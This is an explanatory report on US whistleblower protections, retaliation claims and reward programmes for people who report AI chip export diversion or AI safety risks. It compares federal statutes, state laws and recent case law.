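# Whistleblower protection and retaliation at AI companies and AI hardware distributors

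## Who reports misconduct and how retaliation claims work

A whistleblower is someone who reports suspected wrongdoing at an organisation where they work or used to work. They may report it to a manager, a public authority or the press. Retaliation is harm an employer does to someone for reporting, such as dismissal, demotion, threats or a lawsuit. The United States and the European Union both have laws against retaliation, but these laws cover only some reports, depending largely on what was reported and also on who received the report.

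Reports of misconduct in the AI industry fall into two broad groups. People who sell, ship or install AI hardware may find that it is going to buyers whom US law bars from having it. People at companies that train AI models may learn that a model is more dangerous than the public knows, or that the company skipped a safety check it had promised. Smuggling chips is a crime, but skipping a promised safety check may be legal.

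### What people along the chip supply chain see

Export controls require a government licence to send listed goods or technology to certain countries or users. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces them, and since October 2022 it has applied them to the advanced chips on which companies train and run AI models. BIS said in its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that it did so because China uses such chips for military planning, autonomous military systems and weapons design, including nuclear weapons. Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the end user as well as the destination. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) advised exporters and resellers that they also need one if the end user or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms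 embargo. A seller therefore needs a licence to supply these chips to a data centre in Singapore that belongs to a Chinese group.

A designer such as Nvidia has a contract manufacturer make its chips and sells them to server makers, which build them into racks of servers. Some servers go straight to a large customer. Others go to a distributor, which buys hardware and resells it, perhaps to a smaller reseller. A crew then installs the servers in a data centre. Diversion, the movement of controlled goods to a forbidden destination or user, can happen at any of these handovers, and each employee along the way sees only part of it.

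Sales staff see the orders, and BIS tells them to be wary of customers who bought no advanced chips before October 2022 or whose purchases jumped afterwards, and of buyers who give a home address for more chips than a household could use. Compliance staff see the end-user certification, a signed statement of who will use the hardware and for what. BIS suggests that they also ask for the installation address, the location of the parent company's headquarters and, if the buyer plans to resell, the name of the next customer. Warehouse staff see the physical evidence. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a think tank, describes Chinese chip sellers who work with several distributors, use shell companies overseas and relabel shipments as tea or toys.

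Installation crews know whether a site has the power, cooling and floor space to run what it ordered, and they may also see the machines being removed. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relays a report by the news site The Information, based on unnamed sources, that data centres in permitted countries installed Nvidia chips, server companies inspected them, and smugglers then dismantled the equipment and shipped it to China for the AI company DeepSeek.

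The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* (March 2026) describes an alleged scheme to deceive both company auditors and government inspectors. Prosecutors allege that a co-founder of a US server maker, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker had a Southeast Asian company order about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, using records that falsely listed that company as the end user. A logistics firm allegedly repacked the servers in unmarked boxes before they were sent to China. When the server maker's compliance staff audited the stock in August 2025, they found non-working replicas, some of the thousands the group had allegedly set out. Before a later Commerce Department inspection, the broker and an associate allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen serial-number labels and move them to the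 replicas. The case has not reached a verdict, and the defendants are presumed innocent. The server maker, Supermicro, noted in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that it is not a defendant.

If the prosecutors are right, the people responsible for catching diversion were shown a staged scene, while packers at a foreign logistics firm handled the real shipments. A law that protects only a company's own employees would do little for those packers. C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, also identifies intermediaries as a weak point in its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026). It says BIS already requires exporters to trace end users, but enforcement gaps remain, and closing them will take stricter checks on intermediaries.

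A well-founded internal warning, such as an email from a shipping clerk, may legally oblige a company to stop a sale. BIS forbids companies to proceed with a sale once they have "knowledge" that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. It also forbids them to "self-blind", or avoid finding out. Such warnings help regulators, but people who would have earned a commission on the sale may resent the clerk.

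### What people inside an AI company see

At a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general AI models, the evidence is mostly documents and conversations. Staff who test a model before release know what it did in the tests and how long they had to run them. Those who deal with outside testers know how much access the testers got, who paid them and what they may publish under their contract. People present for a release decision know whether the company followed its own safety policy. Security engineers know who could copy the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and whether anyone would notice.

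Outsiders know much less than employees about AI developers' practices. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, observed that most information about these practices comes from what developers choose to disclose. It cited a 2024 index that scored 14 major developers on openness. They averaged 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about how they reduce those risks. The scores are two years old, but a test result that a company keeps to itself still reaches the public only if an employee passes it on.

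Bommasani and colleagues define whistleblower protections as legal safeguards against retaliation for reporting misconduct, and they note that many existing protections focus on violations of the law. Employees who report other dangerous conduct may therefore not be protected. In their example, a company releases a model without following its published safety procedure, which breaks its own policy and may be dangerous but may not break any law. They suggest that lawmakers consider also covering good-faith reports of risk, as some cybersecurity practices do.

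Both hardware companies and AI laboratories can break the law, and both can create dangers lawfully. *Investigations of Nvidia mount amid growing questions of AI chip sales* (Appel, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee said Nvidia had sold at least 879,000 high-powered AI chips to companies with links to the Chinese military, after the Commerce Department approved the sales. An Nvidia employee who objected to those sales would have been warning about a danger that the government had licensed. An AI company can commit fraud or break export law like any other company.

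Under most of the US statutes that the Labor Department enforces, an employee who reports misconduct needs only a reasonable, good-faith belief that it was unlawful. A clerk who reports a suspicious shipment can therefore keep her protection even if the shipment turns out to have a licence. Because the belief must be about unlawful conduct, a researcher who correctly reports a serious danger can have no protection if no statute forbade it.

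### At-will employment and the four elements of a claim

Employment in nearly every US state is at-will by default, which means an employer may dismiss a worker at any time, for no reason or for any reason the law does not forbid. A worker fired for raising a concern has a claim only if a statute, a contract term or a court-made exception prohibits dismissal for that reason.

Retaliation statutes provide such exceptions. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the Labor Department agency that investigates many retaliation complaints, handles them under 25 statutes. According to OSHA's summary, all 25 share four elements.

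The worker must have made a protected disclosure, meaning a report that meets the statute's conditions on what is reported, who receives it and what the worker believes. The broader legal term "protected activity" also covers actions such as testifying or refusing unsafe work. A report to a supervisor often counts as a protected disclosure, but a statute may exclude certain recipients or workers, and whether it covers contractors is a common question.

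The employer must have known about the report, meaning that someone who took part in the decision against the worker, or influenced it, knew or suspected who made the report. OSHA's manual for investigators gives the example of a complaint about the only lathe in a plant, which one person operates. A tip to BIS about a shipment that a single clerk handled would likewise lead the employer to suspect that clerk. If the executive who signs the dismissal knew nothing but followed the advice of a supervisor who did know and wanted to punish the worker, the supervisor's knowledge and motive count as the executive's. Lawyers call this the cat's paw theory.

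A retaliation claim also requires harm, which OSHA defines as any action that could dissuade a reasonable employee from reporting. Dismissal qualifies, and so can a transfer to less interesting work, criticism of the employee to other employers, or a threat to call the immigration authorities. That last threat is especially serious for anyone whose visa depends on the job.

The last element of a retaliation claim is a causal link between the report and the harm. Few managers write down that they are firing someone for complaining, so the proof is usually circumstantial, such as a short gap between the report and the dismissal, a manager who turned hostile, colleagues who kept their jobs after doing what the employee was supposedly fired for, or an explanation that keeps changing.

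### The but-for test and the contributing-factor test

Statutes differ in how strong that link must be. Under the but-for test, the worker must show that the employer would not have acted as it did without the report. OSHA's manual takes its method from the Supreme Court, which changes one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes. If the worker would still have the job had there been no report and everything else stayed the same, the report was a but-for cause. It need not have been the only reason or even the main one. The manual also calls such a cause "independently sufficient", which is imprecise because two causes can each be necessary when neither would have been enough alone.

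The contributing-factor test is easier for the worker, who only has to show that the report played some part in the decision. To avoid liability, the employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have made the same decision without the report. OSHA explains "clear and convincing" as "highly probable or reasonably certain".

The leading case, *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), came from a bank. Trevor Murray, a research strategist at UBS, told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to slant his reports. The supervisor had recently given him a strong review but now recommended removing him, and UBS dismissed him about a month after his second complaint. A jury awarded him $903,300. An appeals court threw out the verdict because the jury had not been required to find "retaliatory intent", but the US Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling. A worker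 can therefore win without showing hostility, which is only one way to prove that the report contributed to the employer's decision.

Murray still lost his verdict, because the same appeals court, the Second Circuit, objected to a different part of the jury's instructions in *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025). The instructions defined a contributing factor as one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision. The majority held, with one judge dissenting, that a report must actually help cause the dismissal. Murray petitioned the Supreme Court again in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2025), counting eight other appeals courts that use the broader wording, but the justices declined to hear the case on 24 November 2025 (SCOTUSblog, *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*, 2025). The test therefore varies somewhat by region. The Second Circuit covers New York. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California,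 where many AI companies are based, is among the courts that have used the broader wording.

### An invented dismissal under each test

Suppose an engineer at a server maker writes to the compliance office, copying her manager, that a customer's data centre lacks the cooling to run the 400 servers it has ordered. She suspects the servers are bound for China. Six weeks later the company dismisses her, citing her performance. Her last review, four months earlier, was good. She has since missed two deadlines, but so have two colleagues who kept their jobs. Assume a statute protects her report.

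She can show three of the four elements fairly easily. Inadequate cooling is on BIS's list of red flags, so her belief was reasonable even if the customer turns out to have a second building. Her manager read the email, and dismissal is plainly harm. The dispute is about why the company dismissed her. An OSHA investigator would check whether she missed the deadlines, what the company's rules provide for in such cases, and how it treated others who missed theirs.

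Under the but-for test, the engineer must persuade the court that she would still have her job, despite the missed deadlines, if she had never sent the email. The company will cite the missed deadlines as its reason and offer evidence of them, but it does not have to prove that they were decisive. The engineer has the burden of proof, so she loses if the judge is undecided.

Under the contributing-factor test, the engineer can concede that the deadlines were a reason for the dismissal, even the bigger one, as long as the email also contributed to it. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the engineer even without the email, which is hard to prove because the two colleagues kept their jobs.

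Courts do not put percentages on these standards, but percentages make the differences easier to see. If the judge finds that the email played a substantial part, but thinks it 60% likely that the company would have dismissed her over the deadlines alone, she loses under the but-for test because the email probably made no difference to the outcome. She wins under the contributing-factor test because 60% is well short of "highly probable". A few environmental statutes use an intermediate test, the motivating-factor test, under which the employer need only show that it would more likely than not have acted anyway, so 60% is enough for the company. At 95%, the employee would probably lose under all three tests.

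The Second Circuit's narrower definition would matter if the company had already decided to dismiss her when she wrote, and the only effect of her email was that someone called a lawyer first. A juror looking for any effect at all might count that call, but the Second Circuit, which used nearly the same example, would not. The company might win in either court if it could prove when it made the decision, so the wording probably matters most when the employer has few records of the timing.

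### Protection, confidentiality and rewards

The protections described so far apply after an employer has retaliated. By the time a claim begins, the worker has usually lost the job and can seek reinstatement or compensation.

Confidentiality works earlier, by keeping the employer from learning who made the report. Bommasani and colleagues include secure and possibly anonymous reporting channels in a sound design. In a small team, though, anonymity offers weak protection because a manager can often guess who made the report. An employer who guesses correctly and retaliates has "suspected" the worker, which satisfies the knowledge element of a retaliation claim. Someone who reports in secret may later have to prove that the employer knew or suspected who they were, and the claim fails without that proof.

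A reward programme is instead meant to encourage people to come forward in the first place. It pays the whistleblower a share of any penalty the authorities collect because of the report, whether or not anyone retaliated. CNAS has proposed a whistleblower incentive programme for chip smuggling. A likely reason is that, by its figures, the estimated profits from just three smuggling cases reported in 2024 exceeded BIS's annual enforcement budget. Because the reward comes from a penalty, such a programme pays nothing to an employee whose company did something dangerous but legal. A legislature can enact any one of the three tools without the others.

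## US law for people who report export violations

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the statute behind US export controls, does not prohibit employers from dismissing someone for reporting a violation, and it pays no rewards. An employee who reports a diverted shipment must rely on federal or state laws written for other purposes, most often to fight fraud. Whether any of them applies can depend on details such as whether the employer's shares trade on a stock exchange and which agency received the report.

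### What ECRA does for the person who reports

ECRA's list of unlawful acts, in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* (2021), includes unlicensed exports, false statements, altered licences and missing records, but not retaliation. The U.S. Code's *Enforcement* section, in a copy from April 2026, lets the Commerce Department subpoena records, seize goods and make arrests. It does not let the department order a company to rehire someone, and it gives whistleblowers no share of the penalties that result from their tips. The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* would add rewards and protection for whistleblowers to ECRA, but the bill was pending in the House in June 2026, according to whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026).

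The act does put duties on employees. The ban on knowingly going ahead with an illegal sale applies to individuals as well as companies, and it covers storing, transporting and forwarding the goods. A clerk who works out where the servers are going and then processes the next order may therefore be breaking the law. A wilful violation carries up to 20 years in prison. Anyone who has made a statement to the Commerce Department about a licence must notify the department in writing as soon as they learn that a material fact has changed. ECRA can therefore require an employee to report a diversion, but it does not stop her employer from dismissing her for doing so.

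The U.S. Code gives tips to BIS some secrecy. It bars public release of evidence from an investigation, even in answer to a freedom-of-information request, unless the Secretary of Commerce decides that release is in the national interest. Congressional committees can still obtain the evidence, and BIS shares it with other enforcement agencies. The rule covers investigation files in general and gives the person who sent the tip no personal right to anonymity.

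Reporting a violation does not give the person who reports it immunity. ECRA applies the general federal rules on witness immunity only when the government compels someone to give evidence and that person invokes the privilege against self-incrimination. A warehouse worker who packed illegal shipments and then contacts BIS voluntarily does not meet those conditions. The company has more to gain from coming forward, because the Commerce Department may reduce a civil penalty for a violator that cooperated in disclosing the violation. An employer could dismiss the worker who found a violation, then disclose it and earn that reduction.

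### Federal retaliation laws that might fill the gap

Six sets of federal provisions could apply to someone who reports an export violation, though Congress wrote none of them mainly to address export controls.

| Law | Who can use it | What they must report | To whom | Deadline | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, section 806 | Employees of listed companies, their consolidated subsidiaries and their contractors | Mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a breach of a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule, or fraud on shareholders | A supervisor or internal investigator, a federal agency, or Congress | 180 days, to the Labor Department | Reinstatement, back pay, special damages, legal costs |
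| Dodd-Frank Act | Individuals who report to the SEC | A possible breach of securities law | The SEC, before the retaliation | Generally six years, in court | Reinstatement, double back pay, legal costs |
| 18 U.S.C. 1513(e) | Anyone, but only prosecutors can enforce it | Truthful information about a possible federal crime | A federal law enforcement officer | Five years for prosecutors | None for the worker; up to ten years in prison for the retaliator |
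| False Claims Act | Employees, contractors and agents | False claims on government money | The government or the employer | Three years, in court | Reinstatement, double back pay, special damages, legal costs |
| Contractor statutes (41 U.S.C. 4712 and 10 U.S.C. 4701) | Employees of federal contractors, subcontractors and grantees | Mainly waste or lawbreaking connected with a federal contract | An internal investigator, an inspector general, law enforcement, or Congress, among others | Three years, to the agency's inspector general | Reinstatement, back pay, damages, legal costs |
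| Anti-Money Laundering Act | Most private-sector employees, but not those of insured banks | Breaches of money-laundering rules or sanctions | A supervisor, the Treasury, the Justice Department, another federal agency, or Congress | 90 days, to the Labor Department | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages, legal costs |

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 806 of the act is the natural starting point for an employee of a large server maker. It protects internal reports and uses the contributing-factor test, which is easier for employees to meet. But it covers only a list of violations, and a manager who reports that servers went to Shenzhen without a licence is not protected unless her report also describes a fraud.

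Diverting export-controlled goods usually requires someone to lie about the end user, and lying by email to obtain property can be wire fraud. The Supreme Court made that argument easier in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), which held that someone who obtains money or property through a material lie can be guilty of wire fraud even without intending to cause the victim a financial loss. A smuggler who pays full price for servers but invents the end user has arguably done this. Under section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an employee who reports the smuggler would not have to prove the fraud, only that she reasonably believed it occurred. The section applies to "any conduct" involving wire fraud or the other violations it lists, so it may cover fraud by a customer.

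That argument weakens if her own employer took part in the scheme, since a seller who knows where the goods are going has not been deceived. She would then have to point to another victim, perhaps the chip designer or the company's shareholders. An employee made a similar argument about shareholders in *Smith v. Coupang*, which the law firm Proskauer describes in *Washington Federal Court Refuses to Dismiss SOX Whistleblower Claim* (2025). Smith alleged that he had reported the retailer's transactions with Iranian entities and its weak accounting controls. He conceded that reporting a breach of the law on Iranian transactions was not protected in itself. But a listed company must disclose such transactions in its SEC filings and keep reliable controls over what it discloses. In March 2025 the court found it plausible that Smith had reasonably believed he was reporting a breach of an SEC rule,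 and let his claim go ahead.

Someone reporting a diversion to China would find this argument harder to make. Securities law specifically requires companies to disclose dealings with Iran, but not unlicensed chip sales to China. The whistleblower would have to argue that the sales were large enough to mislead investors about the company's revenue, or that its accounting controls had failed. Saying so in her original email could help her considerably later, though few people who spot a suspicious shipment think about securities law.

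Dodd-Frank, the 2010 financial reform law, offers double back pay and a much longer deadline, but only to people who reported to the SEC before their employer retaliated. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the act did not protect Paul Somers, a manager at a property company, because he had complained only to his superiors. A tip to BIS does not count either. To qualify, an employee must report a possible securities violation to the SEC, and an export breach usually is not one.

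The criminal ban on retaliation in 18 U.S.C. 1513(e) fits export cases better than any of the civil laws. It covers reports to law enforcement officers about any federal offence, including a wilful breach of ECRA. BIS's agents count as law enforcement officers because they investigate crimes. The provision applies to unlisted companies and protects people who are not employees, so it could cover a freelance driver whom a distributor stops hiring. But it does not cover a report made only to a boss, and it gives the worker no claim for her job or her wages. Courts have generally refused to let individuals sue under it. In *DeGuelle v. Camilli* (2011), a federal appeals court did let a dismissed tax employee of S.C. Johnson rely on the provision in a civil racketeering suit. Such a suit requires a pattern of related crimes, so it is not much use to a worker whose employer retaliated only once.

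The False Claims Act protects people who try to stop fraud against the government and lets them sue on the government's behalf for a share of the recovery, normally 15% to 30%. Selling a server to a smuggler normally takes no money from the US government, so there is no false claim. There could be one if a distributor also sold to federal agencies and falsely certified its export compliance to get paid. The contractor statutes are similarly hard to apply. They cover employees of the many server makers that have federal contracts, but a private sale in Southeast Asia has no obvious connection with those contracts.

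### Why FinCEN pays for sanctions tips but not for ordinary export tips

The Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 also set up a reward programme, run by the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau. The programme at first covered breaches of the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering. In December 2022 Congress added three more statutes, most importantly the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). Most US sanctions rest on IEEPA, as do the Treasury's limits on investment in sensitive foreign technology and the Justice Department's rules on sending bulk personal data abroad.

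Export controls used to rest on IEEPA too, because presidents used its emergency powers to keep the regulations in force after the older export statute lapsed. ECRA replaced that arrangement in 2018. The law firm behind whistleblower.law, which represents whistleblowers and supports the Senate bill, notes that the government brought some older export cases under IEEPA. A new case under ECRA does not fit FinCEN's programme in the same way, because Congress did not add ECRA to the list of covered statutes when it widened the programme in 2022.

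A second obstacle is that an award requires what FinCEN's rule calls a "covered action", a case that the Treasury or the Justice Department brings under one of the listed statutes. BIS is part of the Commerce Department, so its civil penalties do not qualify. The law firm Debevoise's *FinCEN Proposes Whistleblower Program to Encourage Tips on Anti-Money Laundering* (2026) lists Commerce Department export controls as outside the programme.

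Whether a tip can earn an award can therefore depend on where the shipment goes. Sending a server to Iran without permission breaches sanctions under IEEPA, and a tip about it could earn an award. If the same server goes to an unsanctioned company in Shenzhen, the seller has breached the export rules but probably no sanctions, so FinCEN has nothing to pay an award from. Since AI chip controls are aimed mainly at China, which is not under comprehensive US sanctions, tips about most of the smuggling described so far would not earn an award.

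### The proposed rule of April 2026

FinCEN proposed detailed rules for the programme on 1 April 2026. In cases where the penalties collected exceed $1 million, the programme would pay the whistleblower 10% to 30% of that amount. FinCEN would normally pay the full 30% if that comes to $15 million or less. The whistleblower must supply information that the Treasury and the Justice Department do not already have. Whistleblowers do not have to be American, and they may stay anonymous by acting through a lawyer.

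The law firm McDermott notes in *FinCEN issues proposed rule to enhance whistleblower incentives and protections* (2026) that the award calculation leaves out forfeited property. That could shrink awards considerably in smuggling cases, where prosecutors often seek forfeiture of the goods and the proceeds. The proposal also gives no amnesty to whistleblowers who took part in the scheme. FinCEN could reduce their awards because of their role, and prosecutors could still charge them.

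To qualify for an award, compliance staff, auditors and company directors would have to wait 120 days after learning of a violation before telling FinCEN. FinCEN wants to give companies time to investigate and disclose the problem themselves, but illegal shipments could continue during the wait. The wait is also longer than the 90 days employees have to file a retaliation complaint with the Labor Department. A compliance manager dismissed a week after reporting a sanctions breach internally would reach that deadline before she could send her tip to FinCEN and keep her claim to an award.

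The statute has banned retaliation since 2021, so the ban does not depend on the proposed rule. It covers internal reports, including reports of suspected money laundering. That may help some people in chip cases, because smugglers also have to move money. An accounts clerk who reports that a customer is paying through a string of shell companies may have a claim that a warehouse worker at the same company would not have. The proposed rule would add procedures, forbid employers to obstruct reports to FinCEN or the Justice Department, and confirm that employees can take retaliation claims to court even if they signed an arbitration clause in advance.

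The rule does not appear to be final. Comments closed on 1 June 2026, and news coverage up to late November shows no final version. FinCEN has said it will start processing and paying awards once the rule is final, but it already accepts tips. In September it invited tips on sanctions breaches linked to Iranian proxies and offered possible awards, according to a notice carried by Newsroom America. Someone who sends a tip now may have to wait for an award until the case is resolved and the rule is final.

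### Can an export case count as a "related" action?

The proposed rule would also pay whistleblowers for "related actions", which Debevoise describes as cases that another appropriate authority brings based on the same information, once that information has led to a successful covered action. McDermott says other federal agencies or states could bring such cases. The law firm Mayer Brown writes in *FinCEN’s Proposed Whistleblower Program* (2026) that FinCEN could share tips with "appropriate agencies and authorities", including BIS. If BIS is an appropriate authority for sharing tips, a BIS penalty could arguably be a related action.

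This is consistent with Debevoise's view that export controls are out of scope, because an export breach cannot start an award but might enlarge one that a sanctions case has already started. Suppose a tip leads the Treasury to fine a distributor $5 million for dealing with a sanctioned company, and BIS to fine it $40 million for unlicensed chip exports. If only the Treasury's fine counts, the whistleblower could expect 30% of $5 million, or $1.5 million. If both fines count, the whistleblower could expect 30% of $45 million, or $13.5 million, since the total is still within the range where FinCEN would normally pay the maximum 30%. If BIS had issued the only fine, the whistleblower would receive no award.

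The argument for related actions is reasonable but too uncertain to rely on yet, because it depends on a rule that FinCEN may still change and on the diversion also breaching sanctions or money-laundering law. An employee usually cannot know in advance which agency will bring a case or under which statute.

### The Justice Department's reward schemes

The Justice Department's Criminal Division began a pilot programme of whistleblower awards in August 2024. In May 2025 it extended the pilot to sanctions offences, trade and customs fraud, and material support for terrorism. According to Mayer Brown, the department may pay up to 30% of the first $100 million in net forfeited proceeds and up to 5% of the next $400 million. For the first $10 million, it presumes that the whistleblower should get the full 30%.

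The pilot pays awards out of forfeited property, so it would suit smuggling cases better than FinCEN's programme does. A conviction for breaching ECRA's controls brings forfeiture of the gross proceeds and the exported goods. If prosecutors netted $40 million from a smuggling ring, the maximum award would be $12 million. However, none of the new subjects is plainly an export-control breach. A lawyer might argue that false end-user paperwork is trade fraud, but awards are entirely at the department's discretion, so the whistleblower has no right to one. Someone who qualifies for another federal reward programme cannot also collect from the pilot.

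The pilot does not explicitly ban retaliation. Prosecutors may count retaliation against a company when they judge how well it has cooperated, which might deter employers but does not reinstate anyone who has lost their job.

In October 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced another program, the Fraud Whistleblower Incentive Program, which pays an up-front award for a tip that leads to criminal charges. Early payment would matter in smuggling cases, where the money may be in foreign accounts that US authorities never reach. But the program is for fraud, so a person with an export tip would again need prosecutors to treat the case as fraud.

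### Four states compared

When an employee reports a violation only to a manager, state law can matter more than any federal statute. The relevant state is generally the one where the employee works, not the one where the company has its headquarters.

| State | Who can use it | What the law protects | Time limit | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California (Labor Code 1102.5) | Public and private employees | Reporting a suspected breach of any federal, state or local law to a public agency, a supervisor or an internal investigator | Three years | Damages, legal costs, a penalty of up to $10,000 |
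| New York (Labor Law 740) | Private-sector employees, former employees and individual contractors | Reporting a suspected breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, to a supervisor or public body | Two years | Reinstatement, back pay, legal costs, sometimes punitive damages |
| Florida (Private Whistleblower Act) | Employees of firms with ten or more staff | Objecting to or refusing to join in a breach of law, or reporting it to an agency in writing and under oath | Two years from discovering the retaliation, four at most | Reinstatement, back pay, damages |
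| Texas (court-made rule) | Private-sector employees | Refusing to commit a crime | Two years | Damages |

California's whistleblower law is the simplest for an export whistleblower, because it covers reports of federal lawbreaking, including breaches of export regulations, and an email to a supervisor is enough. It also bars company policies that stop employees from reporting to the authorities. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, pointed out that the draft of California's report on frontier AI policy overlooked this law. They argued that a new AI law would add little for reports of lawbreaking, which the existing law already covers. If the employer acts against the worker within 90 days of the report, California courts presume retaliation unless the employer offers evidence of another reason. The worker then has to show only that the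 report contributed to the decision.

New York's law is about as broad as California's, and it covers some freelancers whom California's leaves out. An employee who plans to report to a public body must usually make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor first. In a smuggling case this could alert the smuggler, but the law makes an exception if the employee reasonably believes that telling a supervisor would lead to the destruction of evidence.

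Florida protects a sworn written disclosure to an agency only if the employee first told the employer in writing and gave it a reasonable chance to fix the problem. Objecting to an illegal shipment at work is simpler and can also qualify for protection. However, employees who are wrong about the violation may not be protected. In *Gessner v. Southern Co.* (2024), a Florida appeals court required proof of an actual violation, openly disagreeing with another Florida appeals court that had accepted a reasonable belief that the law was broken. The judge can also order the losing side to pay the other's legal fees.

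Texas's whistleblower statute covers only public employees. In *Austin v. HealthTrust* (1998), the state's supreme court declined to create a general whistleblower protection for private-sector workers. They have a narrower protection from *Sabine Pilot Service v. Hauck* (1985), in which a deckhand said his employer fired him for refusing to pump a boat's bilges into the water. Under that ruling, an employer may not fire a worker solely for refusing to commit a crime. A worker who has also missed a couple of deadlines may struggle to prove that the refusal was the only reason. The rule also does not protect someone who reports a crime that a colleague committed.

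### When US protection reaches staff abroad

ECRA's prohibitions cover shipments of controlled US goods from one foreign country to another, and changes of user within a single foreign country, whether or not the people involved are American. But the laws protecting people who report such shipments mostly don't apply outside the United States, because US courts assume that a statute applies only inside the country unless Congress has clearly indicated otherwise.

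On that basis, a federal appeals court decided in *Garvey v. Administrative Review Board* (2022) that section 806 did not protect a lawyer who had worked for Morgan Stanley in Hong Kong. Another appeals court had ruled in *Liu v. Siemens* (2014) that Dodd-Frank did not protect a Taiwanese compliance officer at the company's Chinese subsidiary. Smith's case against Coupang had the opposite result. He was a US citizen working in South Korea for a US company's South Korean subsidiary, but he had raised his concerns with supervisors in both countries and alleged that people in Washington state or California had decided to dismiss him. The court considered his citizenship, his contract, where his supervisors were and where he worked, and found that the "locus" of his employment was in the United States.

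Proskauer, which writes from the employer's side, says the decision departs from many recent ones and may prove an outlier. It was also an early ruling on whether Smith could proceed with his claim. For now, the decision may help Americans posted abroad whose bosses are in the United States, but it offers much less to local staff.

Two provisions do reach further. Congress expressly applied the criminal ban on retaliation to conduct abroad, so US prosecutors could in principle charge a foreign manager who punished an employee for tipping off BIS, though they would still have to get custody of the manager. FinCEN's proposed awards are also open to most foreigners, so a salesperson in Singapore could one day collect an award for a sanctions tip but have no US claim for the job she lost by sending it.

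### One diverted shipment and three employees

A publicly traded server maker in California sells 200 servers to a private reseller in Texas with 40 staff. The reseller sends them to a data centre in Malaysia, and a freight record shows they then went on to Shenzhen. Three people see the record, and each sends their own boss the same email: "These servers have gone to China without a licence." All three lose their jobs a month later.

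The first is a shipping clerk at the reseller in Texas. Sarbanes-Oxley does not help her, since her employer is not listed and being a customer of the server maker is a weak basis for calling it a contractor. Texas law does not protect her for sending the email. She might have a claim if her boss had told her to process the next shipment and dismissed her solely for refusing, because knowingly forwarding the goods could be a crime. If her email had also said that the customer paid through shell companies and seemed to be laundering money, the Anti-Money Laundering Act might cover her, provided she complained to the Labor Department within 90 days.

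If she had contacted BIS before losing her job, and the reseller had fired her for it, her boss could face prosecution. She would still have no clear right to reinstatement and would get no reward for reporting the export violation.

The second, a manager at the server maker in California, has a much stronger case. Labor Code 1102.5 protects her email as written. She has three years to sue, and the presumption of retaliation applies because the company dismissed her within 90 days. Protection under Sarbanes-Oxley is less certain because her email does not mention fraud, but she might persuade the Labor Department that she was reporting a lie about the end user, or sales that made the company's accounts misleading. She would have to file that complaint within 180 days. Dodd-Frank would help only if she had also reported a securities violation to the SEC before the dismissal.

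The third is a salesperson in Malaysia, a Malaysian citizen on a local contract with the server maker's subsidiary there. She works for the same corporate group as the Californian manager and sent the same message, but section 806 probably does not protect her. Her best argument would be that executives in California decided to dismiss her, as Smith said of his own dismissal. Her citizenship, contract and place of work all weigh against coverage, and California's Labor Code is unlikely to cover someone who has never worked in the state. If she had told BIS and the company had dismissed her for it, US prosecutors could charge the executives in California more easily than her manager in Malaysia.

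Malaysian law may protect her better if she reports to the Malaysian authorities. The country's Whistleblower Protection Act 2010 protects disclosures to its own enforcement agencies, so neither the email to her boss nor a tip to BIS would qualify. Since July 2025 Malaysia has required a permit to export high-performance US AI chips, so the onward shipment to Shenzhen may have broken Malaysian law as well.

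## US law for people who report AI safety risks

California's Labor Code 1102.5 covers most people who work on the leading AI models, but it protects only reports of lawbreaking, and releasing a dangerous model is not in itself a crime. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees who signed the "Right to Warn" open letter in 2024 complained that many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated.

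### How much dangerous conduct is still legal

Bullock and Arnold (2025) illustrate the gap with a hypothetical case in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*. A company's tests show that its new model, if a user bypasses the safeguards, can plan and carry out cyberattacks that would cripple critical infrastructure and cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. In a hurry to match its rivals, the company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to bypass, releases the model and publicly misstates the test results. An employee then confidentially reports the real results to a government agency. In June 2025, Bullock and Arnold thought it highly uncertain whether the company had broken any law, and doubtful that the employee would have a claim if the company fired her.

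California has since made more of this conduct illegal through *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and it bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. It also bars all frontier developers from making such statements about catastrophic risk from their models. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

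A large developer that skips a safety procedure promised in its framework therefore now breaks state law, so an employee who reports this is reporting a legal violation. SB 53's own whistleblower section covers safety staff, but a clause in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* preserves other employees' right to report breaches under section 1102.5. That section also protects employees who report deceptive practices under consumer law, which may include telling customers that a product passed a test it failed.

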